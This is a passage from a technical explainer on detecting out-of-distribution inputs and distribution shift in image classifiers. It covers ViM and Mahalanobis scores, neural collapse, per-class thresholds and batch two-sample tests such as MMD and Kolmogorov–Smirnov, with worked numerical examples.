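Here d_0 is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training embeddings. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two distances nearly cancel. Subtracting d_0 raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%.

### ViM, which combines the two

An embedding usually contains more numbers than there are classes, so it can move in many directions without changing any logit. With 512 numbers and three classes, there are at least 509 such independent directions. A score based on logits can't detect these movements, and a score based only on distance doesn't use the last layer's weights, which show how strongly the embedding supports each class.

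Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two kinds of information. They shift the origin so that the last layer no longer needs its added vector b, and find the subspace that contains most of the variation in the training embeddings. The residual r(z) is the length of the part of z that lies outside this subspace. They multiply it by a constant α and treat the result as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class:

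score = exp(α r(z)) / [exp(α r(z)) + sum of exp(logit k) over all classes k]

The constant α is the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average residual, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. The score ranks inputs in the same order as α r(z) + energy (with T = 1), so ViM is the energy score plus a penalty for unfamiliar components of the embedding.

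The size of the subspace is a hyperparameter. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the original recommendation of 1,000 dimensions for embeddings with at least 2,048 dimensions, 512 for those with 768 to 2,047, and half the embedding's dimensions for smaller ones.

### Two inputs that the scores rank differently

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and there are two equally common classes, with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity. A last layer with weights (−3, 0) and (3, 0) gives the correct class probabilities.

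The point (3, 5) has logits of −9 and 9, so the softmax gives the second class a probability of almost 100%, but the point's squared distance from the nearest mean is 25. The point (0, 0) has logits of 0 and 0, so its confidence is 50%, but its squared distance is only 9. The table shows both points' scores and which points each detector flags when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary embeddings.

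| Score | What a high score means | (3, 5) | (0, 0) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − largest softmax probability | The classes are hard to tell apart | Almost 0% | 50% | (0, 0) |
| Energy | No class has a large logit | −9.0 | −0.7 | (0, 0) |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | The embedding is far from every class | 25 | 9 | Both |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | It is far from every class, compared with its distance from the training data as a whole | −0.9 | 9 | (0, 0) |
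| k-nearest-neighbour distance, without normalization | Few training examples are similar | Higher | Lower | Both, with enough training data |
| ViM, as α r(z) + energy | Unfamiliar components outweigh the evidence for known classes | 47 | −0.7 | (3, 5) |

The scores disagree because a classifier doesn't need to know how common an embedding is. In this example, the probability density of an embedding is:

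log p(z) = −energy − ½‖z‖² + constant

The term ½‖z‖² is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax. Energy also omits it, so (3, 5) has lower energy than (0, 0), even though embeddings near (3, 5) are about 6,000 times rarer.

Relative Mahalanobis distance also ignores the vertical coordinate, because the two classes don't differ in it. ViM misses unusual horizontal positions in this example, because its subspace is the horizontal axis. The residual of (0, 0) is therefore zero, and ViM scores nearly half of ordinary embeddings as more unusual than (0, 0).

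Normalization can reverse a ranking as well. Dividing (3, 5) by its length gives about (0.51, 0.86). We can't normalize (0, 0) because it has no direction, but a point just above it, (0, 0.1), becomes (0, 1). After normalization, (0, 1) is about 1.41 from the nearest normalized class mean, while (0.51, 0.86) is about 0.99 from its nearest.

Which ranking is more useful depends on what caused the unusual embedding. If a new scanner moved an ordinary pneumonia image to (3, 5), the prediction may still be right and an alarm unnecessary. If the image at (3, 5) instead shows an unknown disease that shares some features with pneumonia, the prediction is wrong despite near-certain confidence. No score computed from the embedding or logits can distinguish these cases, because both images have the same embedding and therefore the same logits.

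### Refinements in 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others. Where it worked badly, the lengths of the embeddings varied much more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance would allow. Images with short embeddings got low scores whether or not they were OOD, so the detector could miss even a plain black image.

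The remedy is to divide every embedding by its length, both when computing the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. This improved detection of new classes for 41 of 44 networks trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. In two of the three exceptions, embedding lengths already varied about as much as expected.

Normalization isn't always the best choice, however. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, make its strength adjustable:

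normalized z = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and β = 1 scales it to length 1. An embedding of length 4 would have length 2 with β = 0.5 and 16 with β = −1. The best value varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, so the researchers chose β for each network from the geometry of its in-distribution embeddings, without using OOD data. The average gain was small. Across 12 networks, mean FPR@95 was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with full normalization and 35.3% with the chosen β.

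*TriScore* (2026) adjusts the energy score for a similar reason. Some classes have larger logits than others on in-distribution data, even when the evidence for them in a particular image is no stronger. Images that resemble such a class therefore get a low energy and look in-distribution. The method subtracts each class's average logit on in-distribution data before computing the energy.

### Do length and angle separate the kinds of shift?

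If the last layer has no added vector b, each logit depends on the length of the embedding and on its direction:

logit k = ‖z‖ ‖w_k‖ cos φ_k

Here w_k contains the last layer's weights for class k, and φ_k is the angle between w_k and z. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use this to split one score, U, into two factors:

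U = largest logit − average logit = g × h

g = ‖z‖

h = largest value of ‖w_k‖ cos φ_k − average value of ‖w_k‖ cos φ_k

U indicates how far the softmax probabilities are from equal, so a low U suggests an unusual input. The paper links the length g to covariate shift, on the expectation that a network responds more weakly to, say, a noisy image. It links the angle score h to new classes, which it calls "concept shift", because the embedding of an unfamiliar object should not point clearly toward one known class. If blur halved the embedding of the X-ray in the earlier example, g would halve, h would stay the same, and U would fall from 0.97 to 0.48.

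To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score detected images from three other datasets. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as motion blur. CIFAR-100 has other classes in a similar style, and the house numbers of SVHN differ in both style and class. The researchers also modified the network by adding two small layers that adjust the logits for each input, which was meant to make the length and angle more sensitive to unusual inputs. The modified network had these AUROCs:

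| Test data | What differs from CIFAR-10 | Length g | Angle score h | Product U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Image quality | 76.8% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes | 89.1% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | Both | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

As predicted, the length score did better on the corrupted images and the angle score did better on the new classes, but only by 2 or 3 percentage points. Both scores responded to both kinds of shift. A version of the network with only the layer meant to improve angles reached 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C using the angle score, about the same as the length score in the full version. In an ordinary network, the angle score beat the length score even on motion-blurred images, so the expected pattern appeared only with the modified training.

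*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* acknowledges on its project web page that covariate and concept shift almost always occur together in images. Noise, for example, also makes it less clear which class an image belongs to, so both scores can change at once.

The scores can be misleading even when only an image's style has changed, as the two-point example shows. Moving an embedding from the class mean (3, 0) to (3, 5) raises its length from 3 to 5.8 and lowers its angle score from 3 to 1.5, while U stays at 9. If a new scanner caused this movement, the image would look more familiar than before by its length, but like a new class by its angle score.

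Later work only partly supports the idea that unusual inputs have short embeddings. *T2FNorm* (2023) reports that in-distribution embeddings are generally longer, and attributes this to units becoming active when an input contains features they learned in training. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also states that unfamiliar images often have shorter embeddings, but notes that even unrecognizable images can activate a network strongly. Müller and Hein find that the pattern doesn't hold in general and attribute the earlier results mostly to simple networks and very long training.

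Much of this evidence concerns new classes rather than covariate shift. If new classes also shorten embeddings, we can't tell from a short embedding which of the two has occurred. Length and angle may be useful in a detector, but the evidence doesn't support using them to diagnose the kind of shift.

### Label shift changes the alarm rate but not the scores

A change in prevalence leaves the score of every input the same, but it can change how often the detector raises an alarm:

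alarm rate = sum over all classes y of p(y) × (share of class y that the detector flags)

Suppose a detector flags 2% of images from a common class and 32% of images from a rare one. If 90% of images belong to the common class, the alarm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If the classes become equally common, the alarm rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%, even though the images within each class look the same as before.

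Mahalanobis distance can easily produce such a large difference between classes, because the shared covariance is an average weighted toward common classes. For example, with a single coordinate and Gaussian clusters, the detector would flag 2% of the common class and 32% of the rare class if the rare class's standard deviation were about 2.3 times as large.

A covariate shift could produce the same alarm rate. With the classes still at 90% and 10%, the overall rate would also reach 17% if the detector flagged about 15% of the common class instead of 2%. A label shift can also hide a covariate shift. If the rare class shrank to 1% of inputs, the alarm rate would stay at 5% even if the detector flagged 4.7% of the common class, up from 2%. A change in the alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the class proportions.

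### Setting a threshold and checking it class by class

The usual way to set a threshold is to score a set of in-distribution inputs and choose the value that accepts 95% of them. These inputs should not come from the training data, because networks usually fit training inputs more closely than new ones. With nearest-neighbour distance, a training input would also count as its own nearest neighbour.

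The 95% rate is a convention. For a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays, accepting 99% instead would reduce false alarms from about 500 to about 100, but the detector would miss more of the unusual images.

Earlier studies found that choosing the threshold, or the score itself, by testing it on a sample of OOD inputs biases a detector toward the kind of OOD data in that sample. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) avoids the practice for this reason. Such a sample is still useful for a final test, as long as it wasn't used to choose the threshold or the score.

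False-alarm rates can differ widely between classes even when the overall rate is 5%, so they are worth calculating for each class from labelled in-distribution data. With one of Müller and Hein's ImageNet networks, a Mahalanobis-distance detector raised false alarms in only 634 of the 1,000 classes. After normalization, the number rose to 728. If false alarms were equally likely for every image, about 920 classes would have at least one, assuming the standard 50 test images per class. Normalization therefore spread the false alarms more evenly, but they were still concentrated in some classes.

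These rates are imprecise for rare classes. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 50 images has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for 1,000 images.

If the rates differ too much, one option is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class. In the earlier example, this would raise the threshold for the rare class, so the detector would flag fewer of its ordinary members. However, it would also accept more OOD inputs that the network assigns to that class.

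Even with separate thresholds for each predicted class, the alarm rate still depends partly on prevalence, because the predicted class is sometimes wrong. Suppose a network recognizes every member of the rare class but also assigns 5% of the common class to it. Among 1,000 inputs with a 90/10 split, it would predict the rare class for 100 true members and 45 others, so 69% of these predictions would be right. With a 50/50 split, it would predict the rare class for 500 true members and 25 others, and 95% would be right. A threshold that flags 5% of the inputs predicted as rare under the first split may flag a different share under the second.

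## Which features keep the signal of a covariate shift

Training optimizes a classifier only to separate the classes, so its embeddings may lose information that would show an image came from a different scanner. A network can therefore become more accurate on data like its training data while its embeddings become less useful for detecting covariate shift.

### Neural collapse and effective rank

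Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. If training continues long after the network classifies its training images correctly, the embeddings of each class shrink toward a single point. The points for the different classes end up evenly spaced, and the last layer's weights line up with them. With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle, so an embedding of 512 numbers varies in only two directions across the training data.

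Most networks stop short of full collapse. To see how close one has come, we can split the covariance matrix of its embeddings into two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

Σ_between describes how the class means spread around the overall mean, and Σ_within describes how embeddings spread around the mean of their own class. In the earlier example with a healthy cluster at 0, a pneumonia cluster at 10 and a prevalence of 10%, the between-class variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the within-class variance is 1, or 10% of the total variance, compared with zero under full collapse.

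Effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings really use. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances along its main directions, and dividing each by their sum gives a share p_i:

effective rank = exp(−sum of p_i log p_i over all directions i)

If five directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is 5. Shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.5. With C equally common classes, full neural collapse gives C − 1. (Papers define the term differently. Janiak and colleagues divide the total variance by the largest eigenvalue, which would give 1.1 instead of 1.5.)

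### Why training on one kind of image removes the signal

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is worst when all the training images come from one visual domain, such as tissue slides from one laboratory or satellite images from one sensor. The images then share the same resolution, colouring and noise, so these properties carry no information about the class. Representing them doesn't lower the training loss, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours dropping them. In a simple linear model with weight decay, they show that the best solution keeps only the direction that separates the classes, so a shift at right angles to that direction doesn't move the embedding. They call this effect "domain-sensitivity collapse".

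Training on varied data should preserve more of the signal of a covariate shift. In a large collection of photographs, the setting is often a clue to the class, as water is for fish, so training should help preserve features that also describe the setting.

The paper also gives a bound on how much a shift can change a distance score. Let the class subspace be the few directions that contain most of the variation between classes. Suppose that ordinary and shifted embeddings both lie within a typical distance τ of this subspace, and that the two sets differ by at most ε inside it. For nearest-neighbour distance, the argument leads to:

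difference between the average scores ≤ ε + 2τ

This is because moving an embedding changes its distance from the training examples by at most the distance moved. If ε and τ are both small, the shift has barely moved the embeddings, so the scores barely change. (The paper has 4τ² instead of 2τ, but that term comes from a lemma about squared distances.) A similar bound covers scores based on the logits, because directions outside the class subspace have little effect on the last layer's output.

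A detector can still work when the difference in scores is small. Suppose ordinary embeddings lie 0.01 from the class subspace and shifted ones lie 0.03 from it. A detector that measures this distance would rank every shifted image as more unusual than every ordinary one, for an AUROC of 100%. Mahalanobis distance can magnify such differences because it divides by the variance in each direction. Yang and colleagues reply that practical versions add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits how much they can magnify a small difference.

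Measurements from 40 training runs suggest that the features usually keep some of the signal of a covariate shift. In 38 of the runs, embeddings of out-of-distribution inputs lay further outside the class subspace, on average, than embeddings of in-distribution inputs.

### Eight datasets, six of them collapsed

To test the theory, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each of eight single-domain datasets, leaving out about a third of the classes in most of them. They then tested detectors on the left-out classes and on images from other domains, such as house numbers, textures, landscapes and chest X-rays. The paper defines FPR@95 as the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images, whereas most work reverses the roles of the two groups. Under both definitions, lower is better and guessing gives 95%.

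The table shows the results of Mahalanobis distance on images from other domains. The last column is for a modified training method described below.

| Training data | Classes | Effective rank | Within-class share of variance | FPR@95, ordinary training | FPR@95, teacher-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 1% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 3% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
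| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2% | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77% | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 90% | 46.5% | 33.9% |

In the first six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which the researchers classify as severe collapse. Yoga is doubtful, since most of its variance is within classes. Waste and rocks serve as controls. Images within each of their classes vary so much that the network can't compress them to a point without losing necessary information.

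The measurements support the claim that single-domain training often compresses embeddings severely, but not that this compression is the main reason detectors fail. The detector did badly on rocks, where embeddings collapsed least, and very well on kidney tissue, where they collapsed severely. The kind of image seems to matter more. Error averaged 36% for the four sets of ordinary photographs (food, yoga, waste and rocks) and 9% for the other four. Most of the OOD images were also photographs, so they would have been harder to tell from food than from tissue slides.

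The experiment also isn't a test of pure covariate shift. A house number shown to a network trained on colon tissue differs from the training images in both style and class. A closer test would use colon slides from another laboratory, with the same tissue types.

### Borrowing features from a general encoder

Teacher-guided training, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, uses a second network called DINOv2. This is a general-purpose image encoder that learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. For each training image, the method takes DINOv2's embedding and removes the directions in which the class means differ. The remainder describes how images of the same class vary, for example in texture or lighting. A small extra network then learns to predict this remainder from the classifier's own embedding, and both train together:

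loss = classification loss + λ (1 − cosine similarity of predicted and actual remainder)

The classifier can reduce the added term only by keeping features it would otherwise discard. After training, users can delete DINOv2 and the extra network, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

Across the eight datasets, the average FPR@95 on other domains fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for Mahalanobis distance, from 26.4% to 15.7% for ViM and from 35.0% to 22.7% for nearest-neighbour distance. However, the paper's Mahalanobis figures for individual datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, a drop of about 7 points rather than 12. Classification accuracy rose on average but fell by 4 points on yoga.

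The improvement doesn't closely follow the change in effective rank. On yoga, the rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but Mahalanobis detection didn't improve. The paper's chart comparing rank gains with detection gains omits yoga, food and waste.

If DINOv2 keeps the missing information, the detector could run directly on its embeddings. This worked extremely well for images from other domains, with an FPR@95 of 1.09%. For unseen classes from the same domain, the FPR@95 was 81.21%, worse than the ordinary classifier's 70.1%. On colon tissue the AUROC was 29%, so the detector usually scored unseen tissue types as more typical than the types in the training data. DINOv2's embeddings easily separated tissue slides from landscapes, but their largest differences between slides were not the ones that define tissue types.

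Earlier work tried to prevent the loss by constraining the network. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) limit how much each layer can change the distance between two inputs. In many image networks, a layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than 90% of the distance between those inputs, the layer's outputs must stay at least 10% as far apart as the inputs. The guarantee weakens with every layer, and no smooth map from 150,000 pixel values to 512 features can preserve all distances. The distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of how different two images are, since moving a picture slightly to one side can change nearly every pixel.

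### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, whereas existing scores measure other things. Embedding-based scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known class to choose. In the paper's view, no adjustment to these scores can fix this mismatch, because training a classifier only on known classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

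In one experiment, a network trained to recognize aircraft, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes. It could tell cats from vehicles without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing.

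The researchers then asked how much of a detector's error comes from features that the network never learned. They trained an "oracle" for each pairing of four ImageNet-trained networks with three sets of OOD images. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings of both ordinary and OOD images, which a real detector never has. They attribute its remaining error (100% minus its AUROC) to indistinguishable features. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate embeddings that a linear one can't.

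Other errors come from irrelevant features, which are directions that add to Mahalanobis distance without helping to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs. Using the OOD data to choose how many main directions to keep raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best choice for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others. Without examples of the OOD data, there is no way to tell which directions to use.

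Logit-based scores have the same problem with indistinguishable features, and they also fail to separate uncertainty about which label fits an image from uncertainty about whether any label fits. A photograph of a desk and a keyboard is a normal ImageNet picture, but the network may be uncertain which label to give it. Logit-based scores distinguished such images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which aren't an ImageNet class, as they were about ordinary ImageNet images.

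Li and colleagues also test several proposed remedies:

- **Larger encoders.** These learn more features, but progress is slow. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, indistinguishable features accounted for more than 5 points of error on a difficult set of new classes.
- **An extra "other" class.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could recognize bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
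- **Uncertainty about the network's weights.** Bayesian methods measure this, but it shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain possible.
- **Models of the input distribution.** Knowing exactly how common an input is under the training distribution isn't enough. Suppose ordinary measurements follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD measurements follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking measurements by how rare they are among ordinary data gives an AUROC of 86%. Ranking them from low to high gives 92%, but only someone who knows that the OOD measurements are higher would choose that ranking.

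### How far the argument applies to covariate shift

Most of these experiments involve new classes, but a covariate shift hidden by the embedding has different consequences. If a network gives a dog the embedding of a cat, its prediction must be wrong, because "dog" isn't among the possible answers. But if a new scanner changes an X-ray without changing its embedding, the detector misses the change and the network makes the same prediction it would have made with the old scanner. This holds only for changes to individual images. A change in which patients arrive can still make predictions wrong, and it made them badly wrong in the earlier example of the two lung shadows.

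Li and colleagues argue that networks should often cope with covariate shift instead of flagging it. Designers try to make predictions insensitive to changes such as noise or the position of an object, so relying on those predictions to detect such changes conflicts with that goal. One training method, outlier exposure, trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of OOD images. In their experiment, it improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

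A hospital may still want to know that its scanner has changed. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, study this task directly, using four altered versions of ImageNet with the same kinds of objects:

- ImageNet-V2, a new collection made by following the original procedure
- ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renditions
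- ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs
- GenImage, which contains AI-generated pictures

Standard OOD scores struggled with the subtler shifts, and those based on logits did worst. But the network's features did contain the signal, since a classifier trained on labelled ordinary and shifted images reached an average AUROC of 98.6%. The proposed method averaged 98.2% without labels for the shifted images, while a simple nearest-neighbour method averaged only 64.6%. The proposed method starts with known ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture, and provisionally labels the most and least familiar images in the mixture. It then repeatedly extends these labels to similar images and trains a small classifier on the labelled images.

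This is the best reply to the claim that trained features can't support detection. For these covariate shifts, the difficulty was mostly in finding the relevant directions, and unlabelled data from the shifted source were enough to find them. With only 5% shifted images in the mixture, the method still reached 91.6%. (Some of the signal may come from incidental differences, such as image compression, that have no effect on predictions.)

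The reply has limits, because the relevant directions also differ between covariate shifts. A detector trained on ImageNet-C reached only 57% on GenImage and 63% on ImageNet-V2. Li and colleagues are therefore right that no fixed distance suits every shift, even among shifts that preserve the classes. Their stronger claim, that the features may lack the necessary information, has better support for new classes than for covariate shifts.

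An imperfect detector can still be useful. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 between 25% and 46% on each of 12 networks, in tests mostly on new classes. It missed many OOD images, but far fewer than the 95% that guessing would miss.

### Choosing a layer and an encoder

The builder of a detector can choose which layer to use and whether to take it from the task network or a separate encoder.

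Covariate shift may be easier to detect from an earlier layer than from the last one. Gabetni and colleagues compared every block of a vision transformer, an image network made of similar blocks in series, and blocks 3 to 7 of 12 separated ordinary from shifted images most clearly. They suggest that the earliest blocks represent edges and colours that most datasets share, while the last blocks mainly represent the classes. Using block 6 instead of block 11 raised one existing method's average AUROC from 82.1% to 90.6%, but raised their own method's only from 97.0% to 98.2%. Block 11 had therefore kept most of the signal, but in a form that was harder for some methods to use.

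The researchers chose block 6 using the same four shifted datasets they then tested their method on, so a different block may be best for another shift. An earlier layer may also raise more alarms about changes that later layers remove before they affect the prediction.

The choice of encoder can matter even more. The next table gives the averages that Yang and colleagues report for Mahalanobis distance, using their definition of FPR@95. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on the task's labelled data, while a frozen network is not trained further.

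| Source of the embeddings | Images from other domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 made it better at detecting unseen classes but removed much of its advantage on other domains. Its effective rank also fell, so a model that starts with rich features may not keep them. Teacher-guided training hardly helped when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, reducing the error on other domains only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The researchers suggest this is because both networks started with the same features.

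Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a network. Janiak and colleagues found that networks whose accuracy differed by more than 10 points often did equally well at detection. Some networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet matched or beat fine-tuned ones, provided the detector used relative Mahalanobis distance. The error of plain Mahalanobis distance varied by 20 points across the 12 networks, while the average errors of its six variants differed by only 2 points.

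One proposed method for comparing networks without OOD data multiplies two properties of their embeddings of ordinary inputs. These are the number of directions in which embeddings vary within a small neighbourhood, and how steeply the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest on a logarithmic scale. Networks with a lower product tended to detect OOD images better. This is a correlation, and the tests used mostly new classes, so the product may not identify the best network for covariate shift.

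In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) also conclude that the embeddings matter more than the score. They compared a convolutional network trained from scratch with a fine-tuned vision transformer. On the convolutional network, scores based on distances to classes, neighbours or decision boundaries did best for strong shifts. On the transformer, the most consistent scores used gradients or the error in reconstructing an embedding from its main directions. However, the networks differed in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

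The two studies also show why general advice about which directions to keep is unreliable. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier improved several detectors by discarding the directions with the least variance, but those directions provided most of the signal in one of the transformers that Janiak and colleagues studied.

For a network trained on a single domain, it is sensible to run one detector on a frozen general encoder to detect domain changes and another on the task network to detect new classes. If each raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, together they will flag between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how often they flag the same images. It is worth testing both detectors first on images with known changes, such as the same patients scanned on two machines. Testing with unrelated photographs, such as landscapes, would mostly show that the encoder can distinguish them from X-rays.

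## Testing whether a batch of data has shifted

A detector that scores one input at a time can flag only inputs that look unusual on their own, and some shifts produce no such inputs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes a network validated on images from many hospitals but used mostly in hospitals with lower-quality imaging. Every new image resembles some of the validation images, so none is out-of-distribution. But a larger share of the images are now lower-quality, and if the network is less accurate on those, its error rate will be higher than it was in validation.

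A batch can reveal such a change because averaging reduces random variation but preserves a consistent shift. Suppose a new scanner moves every embedding by half a standard deviation along one coordinate. Ranking single images by this coordinate gives an AUROC of only 64%. The averages of 100 old and 100 new images would differ by about 3.5 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 comparisons.

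A two-sample test computes a statistic that measures how different two sets of data are, then a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The usual rule is to raise an alarm if the p-value is below 5%, which produces false alarms on about 5% of unshifted batches.

### Three tests

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares embeddings by their similarity. The steps are:

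1. Compute the embeddings of the reference inputs and the new inputs.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair with a function called a kernel, such as k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / σ). Researchers often set σ to the median distance between the embeddings.
3. Combine the averages: MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.
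4. Pool all the embeddings, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute MMD². Repeat this 999 times.
5. Count the number b of random divisions with an MMD² at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000.

If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.10. If 19 of the 999 random divisions give an MMD² of at least 0.10, the p-value is 2%. With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can detect a change in the spread of the embeddings as well as in their average. Computing the similarity of every pair is slow for large samples.

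**Black box shift detection** compares the network's outputs instead. Lipton and colleagues developed the idea for label shift. The version that most later studies use has three steps:

1. Record the softmax probabilities for both sets of inputs.
2. For each class, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest value of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| over all t. F(t) is the share of inputs to which the network gives that class a probability of t or less.
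3. Convert each statistic to a p-value, and raise an alarm if the smallest is below 5% divided by the number of classes.

The division in the last step is the Bonferroni correction. Without it, ten separate tests at the 5% level could raise a false alarm in up to half of all unshifted batches.

**A domain classifier** is a second model that learns to tell old data from new. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the two sets must differ:

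1. Label the reference inputs "old" and the new inputs "new", and split each set in half.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second halves. If nothing has changed and the halves are equal in size, it should be right about 50% of the time.
4. Use a binomial test to check whether the accuracy differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) presents classifiers trained to tell two samples apart as a simple alternative to older tests. With 200 held-out inputs, a classifier accuracy above about 57% is significant at the 5% level. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method suits small datasets badly, because part of the data goes to training and accuracy can take only a limited number of values.

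A domain classifier can also help people see what has changed by picking out the images it most confidently labels "new". Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, asked 60 people to find differences between two sets of face photographs. When the software grouped similar images using features from a model trained to compare the two sets, 13 participants noticed that the new set had more smiles, compared with 6 when it used features from an ordinary ImageNet network.

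### How many inputs a test needs

For a single KS test at the 5% level, the smallest significant difference is approximately:

threshold = 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n and m are the numbers of old and new inputs. Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 10% to 20% and the network recognizes it almost perfectly. The true difference between the old and new distributions of the network's pneumonia probability is then about 0.1. With 100 old and 100 new inputs, the threshold is 0.19, so the test will usually miss the change. With 1,000 of each, the threshold is 0.06, and the test will usually detect it.

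For a network with ten classes, the Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 0.24 with 100 old and 100 new inputs, and to about 0.08 with 1,000 of each. A larger reference set lowers the threshold only up to a point. With 100 new inputs and an unlimited number of old ones, the threshold for a single test would still be 0.14.

Larger batches take longer to collect, which delays the alarm. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. Their ResNet-18 was 98% accurate on photographs from its own collection and 84% accurate on those from another. Scores for single images distinguished the two collections with AUROCs of only 71% to 77%. The batch tests generally improved with batch size, and one was reliable with just 16 images. However, the researchers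 measured how often the tests flagged shifted batches, and a test that raises too many false alarms would also do well on that measure.

### What the comparisons found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published the founding comparison of these methods, *Failing Loudly*. They applied ten kinds of simulated shift to MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The shifts included noise, rotation, removing images from one class, and adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a network err. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images it affected and the number of new images, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the shifts.

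| New images | KS tests on softmax outputs | MMD on autoencoder features | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not tested | 67% |

The KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. MMD worked best with features from an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compresses each image to 32 numbers. The study did not test MMD on the classifier's own embeddings, so it does not show that outputs detect shifts better than embeddings do.

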